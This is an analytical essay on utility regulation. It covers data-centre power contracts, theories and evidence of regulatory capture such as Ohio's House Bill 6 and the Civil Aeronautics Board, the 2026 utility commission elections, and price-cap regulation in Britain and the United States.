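Minimum-payment contracts shift some of this risk to the data centres. *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) describes a separate class that Virginia's commission created in November 2025 for customers that need 25 megawatts or more. These customers must sign up for at least 14 years, post collateral, and pay at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution costs and 60% of their generation costs, whether or not they use the power. If a data centre's contracted generation cost $100 million a year and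 it never switched on, it would owe $60 million of that. Other customers or shareholders would have to cover the remaining $40 million unless the utility could sell the power to someone else.

The technology companies have promised more than Virginia requires. In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They committed to build, bring or buy the generation their data centres need, to cover the cost of upgrading power delivery, and to pay "whether they use the electricity or not". Klaus and MacCarthy, writing for the Brookings Institution (which receives donations from four of the seven companies), think the pledge is a workable basis for protecting customers but want states to make it enforceable. So far only some states have adopted parts of it. Georgia's legislature considered but did not pass a bill to stop utilities from charging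 other customers for data centres' electricity costs.

Utilities have mixed reasons to support strict terms. They don't want to be left with a useless plant, and *Not every planned data center is a reliable infrastructure investment* (Bello, 2026), by a manager at the power company NextEra, urges them to get better at judging whether demand will last. But a tariff that drives away speculative projects also removes part of the case for building. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) lists the utility profit model among the complications. Upfront payment creates a similar conflict, because equipment that a customer pays for normally stays out of the rate base and earns the utility no return.

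The industry's defenders argue that existing regulation can handle the boom. Aaronson, who spent 17 years at the trade association for investor-owned utilities, calls the regulated model the best way to put grid costs where they belong. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *Ratemaking for a Reliable Grid* (2026) cites prudence reviews and commissions' power to divide costs among customers. The defenders' best evidence is a study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle, which found that large new customers tended to hold rates down from 2019 to 2024 by sharing the grid's fixed costs. Klaus and MacCarthy reply that utilities had spare capacity then and are now running out of it. Ryan Hledik, who co-wrote the study, agreed that the cost of adding capacity could raise other customers' rates.

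Prudence reviews would do little to protect customers if the data-centre boom ended. A utility that relied on a reasonable forecast in 2026 would pass the review even if the data centres never opened, and its other customers would then have to pay whatever the data centres' contracts didn't cover. Their protection depends mostly on the terms that commissions set before construction starts.

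## Evidence on regulatory capture in utilities

Contract terms like Virginia's protect customers only if the commission that sets them wants to protect customers. In 2017 Georgia's commissioners voted to keep building Vogtle against their own staff's advice. They may have believed Georgia Power's forecasts, wanted nuclear power whatever it cost, or favoured the company. People who suspect favouritism call it regulatory capture, which means that an industry's influence leads its regulator to serve the industry at the public's expense. The term doesn't cover an expensive mistake that happens to suit a utility.

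### Why a regulator might side with the company

In the best-known account of regulatory capture, Stigler (1971) argued that an industry acquires regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although nearly everyone now associates the article with the idea.

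The argument is about who has enough at stake to get involved. Suppose a price increase costs each of 2 million households $10 a year. It is worth $20 million a year to the utility, enough to pay for many lawyers and campaign donations. A household would spend more than $10 worth of time reading the rate filing, and it would benefit from a lower price even if someone else did the work. So a small group with a large stake per member outbids a much larger group for influence over the regulator.

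If that were the whole story, regulated prices would be as high as a monopoly's. Peltzman (1976) assumed instead that a regulator wants political support from both sides. Write p for the price, π(p) for the company's profit at that price, and M(p, π) for the regulator's support, which falls with the price and rises with profit. The regulator raises the price until

(support gained per extra dollar of profit) × π′(p) = support lost from a higher price

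where π′(p) is the extra profit from a small price rise. Suppose each unit costs $20 to supply and customers buy 100 − p units. Profit is highest at a price of $60, where the company sells 40 units and earns $1,600. Cutting the price to $58 costs the company only $4 but saves those customers $80, so even a regulator who likes the company has a reason to do it. At a price of $20 the company earns nothing. Raising the price to $22 gives it $156 and costs customers $158, which is a good trade for the regulator if the company offers more support per dollar. The price therefore ends up somewhere in between, and when costs rise, the company and its customers share the increase.

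In Laffont and Tirole's (1991) model, a utility gains from influencing its regulator because its private information about costs lets it earn extra profit. Suppose a utility needs either $90 million or $100 million a year to run its network, and only the company knows which. Lawmakers who want the service in either case must allow it $100 million, so a low-cost company keeps $10 million it didn't need. If the commission's staff then discover the true cost, the company would pay them up to $10 million, in money or in future jobs, to stay silent.

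Laffont and Tirole concluded that lawmakers should respond to the risk of capture by reducing what a company can gain from it. They can tie what the company receives more closely to its actual costs, which leaves it less to gain from hiding them but also less reason to cut them. Rate-of-return regulation does roughly this, so some of its inefficiency may come from a feature that also gives companies less reason to corrupt commissioners.

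### Influence without bribes

*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review that emphasises utilities, covers these models and several others, including lobbying through information and the "revolving door" between regulators and the companies they regulate. These kinds of influence don't require anyone to break the law.

Commissions depend on the companies they regulate for data. The Georgia commission, for example, relied on Georgia Power's forecasts for Vogtle. Commissions also need people who understand utility finance, and most of those people learned it by working for utilities or their large customers. Ohio's governor chose Sam Randazzo, a former utilities lobbyist, to chair the state's commission in 2019. The governor later said that Randazzo was a "well-known subject-matter expert" whose work for the utility FirstEnergy was no secret, according to the Toledo Blade (2021). Commissioners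 may also be thinking about their next job. Tricia Pridemore, who is leaving the Georgia commission, now works for a company that builds data centres, as Sanders (2026) reports in *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait*.

This kind of influence is very hard to tell from ordinary persuasion. A commissioner who keeps agreeing with the utility might have absorbed its way of thinking, or the utility might be right.

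### What would count as proof

Moss and Carpenter, editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), want researchers to demonstrate capture instead of assuming it. They write that the older and more extreme diagnoses "no longer have compelling evidence behind them". In the same book, Carpenter argues that anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, specifically enough that evidence could contradict it. They should also show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it.

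This test is hard to meet. For example, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's estimates suggest that commissions allow utilities excessive returns, but habits like rounding could produce some of the excess without pressure from the companies. Critics could fairly object that the test misses subtle influence, since companies rarely write down their intentions. But if the test required no evidence of cause, any decision that a utility likes would count as capture. Reiss (2012) makes a related objection, that the label "capture" presumes the relationship between regulator and industry is harmful before anyone has examined it.

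Moss and Carpenter's book also distinguishes strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence makes regulation worse but the public is still better off with it. Evidence of weak capture is a reason to fix a commission, but only evidence of strong capture would justify abolishing it.

Sitaraman objects to the way some people describe all of utility law as capture because it benefits companies. Utility law is meant to get infrastructure built quickly, keep service reliable and prevent destructive competition, and a company may well benefit from all of these. But that benefit doesn't settle whether the law is a result of capture. An exclusive territory, for example, can be profitable for a utility and still spare its customers the cost of duplicate wires.

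American utilities lobbied for state commissions to replace local regulation. Besley (2002), in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*, quotes the historian Werner Troesken's finding that gas companies expected state regulators to be more sympathetic to producers. This is strong evidence for Stigler's theory of capture. Yet Troesken thought the change also helped cities, because a local government that might cut prices as soon as the pipes were laid had trouble attracting investors. A regulator who is somewhat friendly to the company is one way to solve this hold-up problem.

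### Elected and appointed commissioners

Governors appoint utility commissioners in most states, but voters elect them in some. If capture works through politics, the two systems should produce different prices.

It isn't obvious why elected commissioners would favour consumers more than appointed ones, because voters also elect the governor who appoints them. Besley and Coate's explanation is that voters have one vote for governor and must use it on schools, taxes, crime and other issues. A candidate for governor can promise the utilities friendly commissioners, and gain their support, without losing many votes. In an election for the commission itself, utility regulation is the only issue, so a party has reason to run a candidate who favours consumers.

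Besley and Coate published their test in 2003. An earlier version compared 40 states that kept the same system for choosing commissioners from 1960 to 1997. Besley reports that households in states with elected commissioners paid about $60 a year less for electricity, in 1992 dollars, after allowing for differences in costs, incomes and population. Prices in those states also changed less when costs changed.

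Researchers in the early 1980s mostly found no such difference between elected and appointed commissions, and Costello's 1984 review concluded that the choice of system probably mattered little to the average customer. Besley thinks the newer results are better because they use decades of data instead of a single year. Some other research is consistent with them. Smart (1994) found lower telephone rates in states with elected commissions, and Formby, Mishra and Thistle (1995) found that electric utilities in those states had lower bond ratings, as one would expect if elected commissioners squeezed their profits. More recent work on 49 states from 1970 to 1997 also found lower rates and less pass-through of costs under elected commissions, even after accounting for states choosing their own system.

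The $60 figure still deserves some caution. None of the 40 states switched systems, so Besley and Coate couldn't compare a state's prices before and after a change. If states that elect commissioners have always had cheap electricity for some reason that the controls missed, Besley and Coate would have mistaken its effect for the effect of elections. The result on pass-through is more convincing, since it depends on how prices within a state respond as costs rise and fall.

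Lower prices under elected commissioners don't prove that appointed commissioners had been captured. Besley and Coate found more power interruptions in states with elected commissioners, using data from 1984 to 1997. Perhaps appointed commissioners allowed utilities too much money, or elected ones allowed too little to maintain the network, or both. The comparison shows that politics affects utility prices, but judging which group was serving the public would require a benchmark for the right price.

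### Do future jobs change commissioners' decisions?

Eckert (1981) followed the careers of commissioners at three federal agencies that regulated transport and communications. About a fifth had come from private jobs related to the industry they regulated, but about half took such jobs after leaving. This is consistent with companies rewarding friendly commissioners, but also with companies hiring former commissioners for their knowledge of how the agency works.

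A better test is to compare the votes of commissioners who later joined the industry with the votes of those who did not. Cohen (1986) did this for the Federal Communications Commission and found only weak and mixed effects. One difficulty is that a commissioner who hopes for an industry job could impress employers either by being lenient or by being tough and competent.

Some states have "revolving-door" laws, which limit the work an official can do after leaving office. Law and Long (2011) compared state utility commissioners with and without these laws. Commissioners under the laws were less likely to go on to private-sector jobs, but they also had less expertise and served for shorter periods. If a commission's main weakness is that it knows less than the company it regulates, a ban on later employment could worsen that weakness while removing a temptation to favor a future employer.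 Wisconsin may soon face this choice, since its governor-elect has promised to bar utilities from hiring officials who oversaw them until those officials have been out of office for two years.

### Ohio's House Bill 6

The evidence from Ohio is direct because it includes a confession by FirstEnergy, which owned regulated utilities in the state. House Bill 6, signed in July 2019, made electricity customers pay about $1 billion to support two nuclear plants owned by the company's subsidiary, FirstEnergy Solutions.

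In a 2021 settlement with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio, FirstEnergy admitted that it and the subsidiary paid more than $59 million to Generation Now, a supposedly independent group controlled by state legislator Larry Householder. The money helped elect Householder's allies, who made him Speaker of the Ohio House, and he then pushed the bill through. A FirstEnergy executive later called him "an expensive friend" in a text message. The company agreed to pay a $230 million penalty (*FirstEnergy charged federally, agrees to terms of deferred prosecution settlement*). A jury convicted Householder in 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison (*Former Ohio House Speaker sentenced to 20 years in prison*).

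The sums fit Stigler's theory well. Spread over seven years, $1 billion is about $30 a year for each Ohio household, even if businesses paid none of it. But customers were not as passive as the theory suggests. Opponents began collecting signatures for a referendum to repeal the law, and more than $50 million of the payments came in the seven months when the companies fought for the bill and then against the referendum.

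FirstEnergy admitted paying $4.3 million in January 2019 for the benefit of the man who became chairman of Ohio's utility commission that April. E&E News' *FirstEnergy says it paid millions for political favors* identifies him as Sam Randazzo. The company said it paid so that he would use the office to advance its interests. In November 2019 the commission dropped a requirement that FirstEnergy's utilities file a rate case in 2024. Randazzo denied wrongdoing and died in 2024 before trial.

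An earlier part of the arrangement may matter more for ordinary regulation. Before joining the commission, Randazzo was the lawyer for a group of industrial electricity users, whose interests often conflicted with FirstEnergy's. In 2015 FirstEnergy agreed to pay him more, and in exchange the group stopped opposing the company's settlement before the commission. Commissions often accept settlements because the parties who normally disagree have all signed, but here the company had paid the other side's lawyer.

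House Bill 6 meets Carpenter's test better than any other utility case here. The company's intentions, its payments and the official action it got in return are all on record. The defence that the public benefited from keeping reactors that emit no carbon dioxide is weak, because the law also subsidised coal plants and effectively ended Ohio's clean energy standards. The guilt of two former executives remains undecided. Their trial ended in a mistrial in March 2026, and prosecutors indicted them again in June (Brown, 2026, *Former FirstEnergy executives indicted again on public corruption charges after mistrial*).

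One proven case doesn't tell us how common bribery is. Commonwealth Edison, the Chicago utility, reached a similar settlement in 2020 over favours to associates of the Speaker of the Illinois House, but nobody knows how many schemes investigators missed. Rate-of-return regulation also isn't to blame for the whole Ohio scandal. FirstEnergy Solutions sold its power at market prices and wanted a subsidy because those prices were too low. Most of the money went to a legislator who could have done a favour for a company in any industry.

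### The Civil Aeronautics Board and new airlines

For four decades the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, decided which airlines could fly between American states and what they could charge. Stigler noted in 1971 that no new trunk airline (a large carrier on the main national routes) had received permission to start since 1938. A Senate investigation in the mid-1970s found that the board received 79 applications to enter the industry between 1950 and 1974 and granted none.

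Congress had wanted the board to prevent ruinous competition in a young industry and to keep small cities connected, and the board did license new local airlines after the Second World War. But decades without a new trunk carrier are hard to justify on those grounds. Fares on flights within California, which the board did not control, were often about half of those on interstate routes of similar length. The board's policy therefore protected the existing airlines and made passengers pay higher fares.

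The airlines gained less than one might think. Since the board wouldn't let them cut fares, they competed with more frequent flights and better meals, and spent much of the extra revenue flying half-empty planes. In the late 1970s the board began to loosen its rules. Congress deregulated domestic fares and routes in 1978 over the objections of most large airlines, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

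Stigler's simple version doesn't explain this ending well, because the airlines were still a small group with a lot at stake, and they lost. Peltzman's version explains it better. By the 1970s the extra flights had used up most of the profit that regulation protected, so the airlines had less to defend, and passengers could see the lower fares in California. Under either version, the board's history is a warning about letting a regulator control who may enter a market. The evidence that the board kept out competitors is much stronger than the evidence that utility commissions set excessive returns on purpose.

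### When customers get angry: the 2026 elections

Voters mostly ignored utility commissions until electricity bills rose sharply and data centres became a political issue. *Blue Wave Trickled Down to Little-Known Utility Commissions* (Krugman, 2026) reports that outside groups spent millions of dollars on the November 2026 elections for these commissions, and that Democrats won some races in Republican states.

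In Georgia, Democrats won three of the five seats on the utility commission over two elections and will control it from January 2027, for the first time in decades. Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power’s regulator for the first time* (2026) reports that high bills were a driving issue in both campaigns. In Arizona, two Republicans conceded seats to Democrats, which ended their party's complete control of the commission (Priest, *Democrats break up all-Republican majority on Corporation Commission*, 2026).

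Democrats did well across these elections, so some of the winners may owe their seats to the party's popularity. Pomerantz (2026) acknowledges this in *These governors won the ratepayer revolt election. They ran on utility accountability*, although he runs a utility watchdog group and would like to credit utility bills. A swing towards Democrats can't explain the result in Alabama, where Jim Zeigler, a Republican who campaigned against data centres, defeated a sitting commissioner of his own party in June, as Hedgepeth (2026) reported in *Alabama’s Self-Proclaimed ‘AI Watchman’ Unseats Incumbent Public Service Commissioner*.

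The issue also reached states where governors appoint the commission (38, by Pomerantz's count). Incoming governors in Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin, Nevada and Maine had promised to appoint commissioners who would put customers first. Besley and Coate assume that voters for governor don't care much about utilities. That assumption fails when bills rise enough, and an appointed commission may then start to behave more like an elected one.

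Peltzman's theory fits these results better than the idea that industry always wins. But public pressure depends on people noticing a problem, and a bill doesn't show whether a utility's spending was justified. Georgia Power says its contract to supply a huge OpenAI data centre in Savannah will be worth $15 a month to a typical household, though Fortune explains that this means offsetting future price increases, so bills won't necessarily fall. The public can't check the figure because the published contract is heavily redacted. Peter Hubbard, one of the three Democrats, wants hearings on why bills are so high and closer scrutiny of Georgia Power's requests. The election is evidence that customers can replace their regulators, but it won't be clear whether they will pay less until the new commission decides some of those requests.

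## Price caps: the theory and the record

Georgia's new commissioners may be tougher on Georgia Power, but they will still set its prices from its costs and its rate base. Britain tried a different method, the price cap, when it privatised its utilities in the 1980s. Under a cap, the regulator decides in advance how fast a company's prices may rise over several years, whatever happens to its costs.

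### Inflation minus X

In 1982 the British government announced that it would sell British Telecom (BT), the state telephone company. Officials wanted to limit its rate of return, but Alan Walters, the prime minister's economic adviser, pointed to the problems this had caused in America and proposed a levy on profits instead. The government asked Stephen Littlechild, an economist at the University of Birmingham, to choose between the two plans. In *Incentive Regulation from the Inside*, Littlechild (2024) recalls that he could recommend neither and, with little time left, borrowed a rule from an abandoned plan for a BT bond.

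The rule he proposed in his report, *Regulation of British Telecommunications' Profitability* (Littlechild, 1983), was

maximum price increase = RPI − X

RPI is the rate of inflation, measured by Britain's retail price index, and X is a number fixed in advance. If inflation is 5% and X is 3, the company may raise the average price of a basket of its services by 2%. The government and BT took about 15 months to settle on an X of 3. The Treasury had wanted between 3 and 5, or perhaps as much as 7.5, while BT wanted zero or at most 1.

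Suppose a company charges each customer £100 a year, which just covers its costs, including the return its investors need. X is 3, and the company cuts its costs by 5% a year after inflation. The table leaves out inflation.

| Year | Price | Cost | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £97.00 | £95.00 | £2.0 |
| 2 | £94.09 | £90.25 | £3.8 |
| 3 | £91.27 | £85.74 | £5.5 |
| 4 | £88.53 | £81.45 | £7.1 |
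| 5 | £85.87 | £77.38 | £8.5 |

Over five years the company keeps about £27 per customer, and the customer's price falls by 14%. If costs had fallen by only 1% a year, the price would have fallen just as much and the company would have lost money. The company also has no reason to prefer capital to labour, because buying a machine that costs more than the workers it replaces doesn't raise the cap.

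In *Has Price Cap Regulation of U.K. Utilities Been a Success?*, Green (1997) explains that Littlechild expected the scheme to be simple to monitor and to reduce the risk of regulatory capture, since it left the regulator little discretion. Littlechild also hoped it would be temporary. He and his colleague Michael Beesley wrote in 1983 that a cap "holds the fort" until competition arrives and is inappropriate where nobody expects competition.

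Within days of the report's publication, an MP named Eggar worried that the formula assumed BT was already reasonably efficient (Hansard, 1983). If the company had a lot of waste to cut, an X of 3 would be far too easy to meet. BT's profits were indeed high by the end of the first cap, and the regulator raised X to 4.5.

### How much of a saving the company should keep

A price cap works like a long regulatory lag that everyone has agreed to beforehand. Economists describe the choice between a cap and full cost recovery with one formula:

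revenue = a + (1 − b) × cost

Here *a* is a fixed sum and *b* is the share of any saving that the company keeps. If *b* is 0, the company recovers exactly what it spends, an arrangement economists call cost-plus. If *b* is 1, its revenue is fixed, as it is under a price cap between reviews.

Laffont and Tirole showed in the 1980s why a regulator might not want either extreme. The utility in the capture example needs either $90 million or $100 million a year, and only the company knows which. Suppose its managers can also cut costs, but each further saving is harder to find. Saving $*e* million costs the company $*e*²/20 million in effort and disruption, so the first million saved costs $50,000 and the tenth costs $950,000. The managers stop when the next dollar of savings costs them *b* dollars, so they save $10*b* million.

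The regulator has to set *a* high enough for the company to survive if its costs turn out to be high. The table shows the result in millions of dollars, assuming high and low costs are equally likely.

| Share of savings kept (*b*) | Customers pay, high-cost company | Customers pay, low-cost company | Average | Windfall to low-cost company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cost-plus) | 100 | 90 | 95 | 0 |
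| ½ | 96.25 | 91.25 | 93.75 | 5 |
| 1 (fixed price) | 95 | 95 | 95 | 10 |

With a fixed price, the company makes every worthwhile saving, but customers pay $95 million even when the service could have cost them $85 million. Cost-plus eliminates both the windfall and the savings. In this example, the best single formula splits the savings equally between the company and its customers. A regulator with better information can offer a stronger incentive. If the two possible costs were only $4 million apart, the best formula would give the company 80% of the savings.

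The regulator can do better still by letting the company choose between cost-plus and a fixed price of just over $85 million. A low-cost company picks the fixed price and makes the savings. A high-cost company would lose money at that price, so it picks cost-plus. Customers pay about $92.5 million on average, and the company reveals its costs by choosing. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, offered electricity distributors a menu of this kind from 2004.

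### What happens at the review

At the end of the five-year example, the company charges £85.87 for a service that costs £77.38 to provide. The obvious next step for the regulator is to cut the price by 10%. Customers will certainly ask for this cut, and the company knows it is coming.

At a cost of capital of 7%, a saving of £1 a year forever is worth about £14.30 today. If the company makes the saving at the start of year one, it keeps the first five years, worth £4.10. If it makes the saving at the start of year five, it keeps only one year, worth 93p. By waiting a year for the new cap, it could keep five years of savings, worth £3.83 after allowing for the delay. With these numbers, the company earns more by holding back any saving it discovers from the third year onwards until the next cap. A regulator can remove the incentive to wait by letting the company keep every saving for five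 years, whenever it makes it, but this doesn't stop the company from exaggerating its future costs. Australia's energy regulator applies the five-year rule to operating costs.

The regulator also needs a basis for the new cap. When Littlechild became Britain's electricity regulator, his office reset the cap on the high-voltage grid by choosing X so that

present value of revenue = present value of (operating costs + depreciation + return on capital)

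The cap is calculated like the revenue requirement in a rate case, but with a forecast of efficient costs in place of a test year. It still gives a stronger incentive than rate-of-return regulation, because the company keeps the difference if it spends less than the forecast. But if the regulator simply bases the forecast on what the company spent in the previous period, and reopens the cap whenever profits look high, the incentive is hardly stronger than under ordinary American regulation.

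Littlechild came close to this in 1994 and 1995, when he had to reset the caps of the 12 regional distribution companies in England and Wales. The government had let them raise prices up to 2.5 percentage points a year faster than inflation, to pay for investment and attract buyers for their shares. One analyst said their earnings grew 64% in the first year, when the market had expected about 4%.

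The companies submitted forecasts for 1995–2000 that implied no real price cut. Littlechild's office answered with assumptions that implied an immediate cut averaging 31%. He knew he couldn't justify all of these assumptions and meant them as an opening bid. How to value the companies' existing assets mattered just as much. Under three methods his staff considered, with the same illustrative assumptions, the present value of what the companies would receive was £0.5 billion, £1.8 billion and £2.75 billion.

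Littlechild set immediate cuts of 11%, 14% or 17%, depending on the company, followed by an X of 2. The companies' share prices jumped, and newspapers called him too lenient. In February 1995 one of the companies, Northern Electric, tried to fight off a takeover by promising its shareholders a package worth £560 million, less than five years after privatisation, and some newspapers called for Littlechild to resign. In March he reopened the review, although every company had accepted the new caps and he had found no significant error in them. The distributors' shares fell by 20%. He later imposed further cuts of 10% to 13% and raised X to 3. In 1997 a new government took back some of the earlier profits through a windfall tax on the privatised utilities.

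Littlechild writes that he faced "an overwhelming media demand for rate-of-return regulation". His account fits the theory, though he has a reputation to defend. Customers will tolerate a windfall only up to a point, and a regulator who takes it back weakens the promise that made the company cut its costs. It's also hard to see how he could have kept the windfall small in the first place, since he says not even the companies knew how much they could save.

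The companies kept trying to save money after the second round of cuts. By 2005 successive caps had roughly halved their distribution charges, after inflation. Some of that reduction came from cutting waste built up under state ownership and some from a lower cost of capital, so the caps weren't responsible for all of it. Customers waited about five years for the first real cut.

### Setting one company's price from other companies' costs

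If the regulator bases a company's price on what similar companies spend, the company's own savings don't count against it at the next review. Shleifer worked out this idea, called yardstick competition, in 1985. Suppose a company sells *q* units at a price *p* and a unit cost *c*, and has to spend R(*c*) on better methods to get its unit cost down to *c*. Its profit is

(p − c)q − R(c)

If the regulator always sets *p* equal to the company's own *c*, the first term is zero and the company has no reason to spend anything on better methods. If *p* is the average cost of the other companies, the company can't affect *p*, so it keeps cutting costs until the last pound spent on better methods saves exactly one pound, which is also the best outcome for society. In Shleifer's scheme, a separate payment, also based on the other companies, covers R. The regulator doesn't need to know the efficient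 cost, because the companies reveal it.

Companies' costs differ for reasons other than efficiency. Suppose three water companies have unit costs of £90, £100 and £110. Under the yardstick their prices are £105, £100 and £95, so the first makes £15 a unit and the third loses £15. That is fair if the third company is badly run, but if its costs are high because it serves a hilly region where pumping is expensive, the rule could bankrupt it through no fault of its own. Shleifer suggested adjusting for such differences statistically, but the companies will argue about the adjustments. One of Littlechild's distributors submitted a regression that explained its costs partly by the number of criminal convictions per head. Companies could also agree not to cut costs, though this gets harder as their number grows.

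Norway uses a partial yardstick for its electricity distributors. From 2007 to 2022, 40% of a distributor's permitted revenue depended on its own costs and 60% on a benchmark calculated from all the distributors, so *b* in the earlier formula was 0.6. The regulator has since raised *b* to 0.7.

### American telephones and power cuts

American regulators adopted price caps mostly for telephones. In 1985 every state regulated its main local telephone company by its rate of return, and by 2000 around 40 states had switched to price caps. The Federal Communications Commission capped charges for connecting long-distance calls in 1991 with a standard X of 3.3 percent, and had raised it to 6.5 percent by 1997. In 1999 a federal appeals court sent the higher figure back to the commission because it hadn't been adequately justified. This suggests that choosing X by formula is no less contentious than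 choosing an allowed return.

Ai and Sappington (2002) compared states from 1986 to 1999 and found that telephone companies modernised their networks faster under price caps and other incentive plans than under rate-of-return regulation. Costs were lower under price caps only where the company faced enough local competition. Profits, total investment and household prices did not differ consistently. This is a modest record for a reform that was supposed to cut costs sharply. Competition was also growing over the same years, so even the faster modernisation may be only partly due to the caps.

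Service quality is a more obvious worry, because a company with fixed revenue can also raise its profit by providing worse service. Ai, Martinez and Sappington (2004) found that telephone service under incentive plans was better on some measures and worse on others.

The evidence for electricity is less favourable. Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka (2010) studied 78 American utilities from 1993 to 1999. Power cuts lasted significantly longer at utilities under incentive plans but were not clearly more frequent. The utilities may have saved money on repair crews, since having fewer crews delays repairs without causing more faults. The increase in duration largely disappeared where plans came with quality standards. States chose their own plans, so other differences between states could explain part of the result. *Ontario's Failed Experiment (Part 1)* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2009) reports that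 reliability also declined in Ontario after ten years of incentive regulation.

A quality standard charges the company for the harm its saving would cause. Suppose a distributor with 2 million customers can save £10 million a year by cutting its repair crews, and the average customer would then lose power for 20 minutes more each year. If customers value a minute of electricity at 40p, the harm is £16 million. A penalty of 40p for each minute each customer loses would make the company keep its crews. At a penalty of 20p, it would pay £8 million, save £10 million and let the power cuts get longer. So the regulator has to know roughly what customers would pay for reliability.

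Such incentives seem to work when the regulator can measure the result. *Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services* (Weiss, Ravillard and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 distributors in Latin America and the Caribbean from 2003 to 2019. After regulators introduced financial incentives for quality, the average duration of power cuts fell by 40% and their frequency by 45%. I expect some of these distributors would have improved anyway as their countries grew richer, but these are large changes. British power cuts also became rarer and shorter after Ofgem attached rewards and penalties to them in 2002.

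### Does the bias towards capital come back?

A cap eliminates the Averch–Johnson effect only while the company's revenue doesn't depend on its own capital. If the regulator adds new investment to an asset base at each review and allows a return on it, the company can again have an incentive to overinvest in capital. Kuosmanen and Nguyen (2019), in *Capital bias in the price cap and revenue cap regulation*, extended the Averch–Johnson analysis to caps of this kind. Kuosmanen and Nguyen (2020) used simulations to apply that analysis to the Nordic countries, where regulators cap a network's total revenue instead of its prices.

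Kuosmanen and Nguyen's *How Harmful Is the Rate of Return Regulation?* also simulates how much the bias hurts customers, by comparing a monopoly under rate-of-return regulation with an unregulated one. With the allowed return apparently set 2% above the cost of capital (7.14% against 7%, say), the regulated company sells 10% more at a price 8% lower, and its customers' gain from the service, beyond what they pay, is 21% higher. But its capital intensity is about 96 times as high. No real network looks like this, and the figure mostly reflects a model in which nothing prevents a company from replacing labour with capital. The direction agrees with the earlier worked example.

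Regulators can also bias the choice by how they compare companies. If they benchmark only operating costs, a company can look efficient by replacing staff with equipment. Benchmarking total costs avoids this, but a company that has just made a large investment may then look inefficient for years. *A new perspective*, a study of 129 Norwegian distributors from 2004 to 2010, proposes testing for this by calculating how much more efficient an investment must make a company to avoid reducing its benchmarked revenue. The general concern is that networks under this kind of regulation will invest too little.

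British regulators tried to remove the bias toward capital spending by pooling capital and operating costs into a single allowance for total expenditure, or "totex". Suppose a water company has to keep storm water out of its sewers. It can build tanks for £50 million or pay landowners £40 million, in present value, to hold the rain back. With separate allowances, the company builds the tanks, because they enter the asset base and earn a return, while the payments would come out of this period's profit.

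With a pooled allowance, the company gets the same budget whether it builds the tanks or pays the landowners. If it keeps half of any underspend, paying the landowners is cheaper and leaves it £5 million better off. The regulator adds a fixed proportion of all spending to the asset base, say 60%, so the tanks add £30 million and the payments add £24 million. If the allowed return is a percentage point too high, as in the earlier 20-year example, the additional £6 million is worth only about £0.4 million to the company, so it pays the landowners.

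Ofgem applied pooling across the energy networks in controls that began in 2013, along with rewards for innovation and good service. It also lengthened the controls from five years to eight, which should have strengthened the incentive to save. The allowances proved too generous, and Ofgem had little room to change them. The Independent Water Commission's *Final Report* (2025) cites a National Audit Office estimate that this cost customers £800 million. Ofgem has since returned to five-year controls. The current one for electricity transmission and the gas networks runs from April 2026 to March 2031, and the one for electricity distribution ends in March 2028.

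The £800 million is the windfall in Laffont and Tirole's trade-off, because Ofgem gave the networks a strong incentive while knowing too little about their costs. Since 2021, Ofgem has adjusted a network's revenue when the network's returns are far above or below the expected level. This protects customers from another large windfall and moves British regulation a step closer to limiting the rate of return.

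### English water

Water companies in England have had price caps since the government sold them in 1989. The National Audit Office's *Pipes and Wires* (2002) notes that the formula in water is RPI plus or minus K, because the companies had to invest so much. At first the caps let prices rise 3 to 7 percentage points a year faster than inflation. Competition was never likely, since nobody will lay a second set of sewers, so a cap meant to last only until competition arrived became permanent.

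Ofwat, the regulator, resets the caps every five years. It came to rely heavily on a version of yardstick competition, in which it estimates a company's efficient running costs from what the better performers have spent. In 2014 it pooled capital and operating costs, because it thought companies preferred "pouring concrete" to cheaper solutions. It also added rewards and penalties for results such as leakage and customer service.

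By 2024 the public was furious about sewage in rivers, and the UK and Welsh governments set up the Independent Water Commission, chaired by Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England. The commission concluded that Ofwat had relied too much on statistical models and failed to keep track of the condition of pipes and treatment works.

Price caps are most dangerous for pipe replacement. If pipes last about a hundred years, a company should replace around 1% of them a year. A company that replaces none for five years will have hardly any more bursts by the next review, and it can report the unspent money as an efficiency saving. Penalties for leaks and interruptions don't prevent this, because the harm comes long after the company has been paid. The Independent Water Commission warned that pooled allowances made the problem worse, since a company could spend its maintenance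 money on something else or pay it out as dividends.

The benchmark can then carry the error forward. If every company spends £90 on maintenance when it should have spent £100, a model based on past spending will treat £90 as the efficient amount. In 2008 Ofwat had the industry revalue all its assets, and the results implied much higher depreciation charges. Ofwat wasn't satisfied with the evidence, so it adjusted the charges of only some companies. Nobody has repeated the exercise since.

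Ofwat also discouraged companies from asking for more money by rewarding business plans that came close to its own view of costs and penalising those that didn't. In the latest review, Thames Water, which had £16.8 billion of debt and the worst record on the health of its assets, submitted a plan asking for more money for maintenance. Ofwat called the plan inadequate and cut the company's allowed return by 0.3 percentage points, worth £141 million. Ofwat said Thames had not provided enough evidence, which may well be true, but a company that expects a penalty for asking will tend to ask for less than it needs.

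Price caps also gave companies an incentive to borrow more. Ofwat based the allowed return on an assumed mix of debt and equity. Debt usually costs less than equity, so a company that borrowed more than Ofwat assumed could keep the difference as profit. As with cutting repair crews, the company lowers a cost below the allowance the regulator set in advance, and someone else bears part of the risk.

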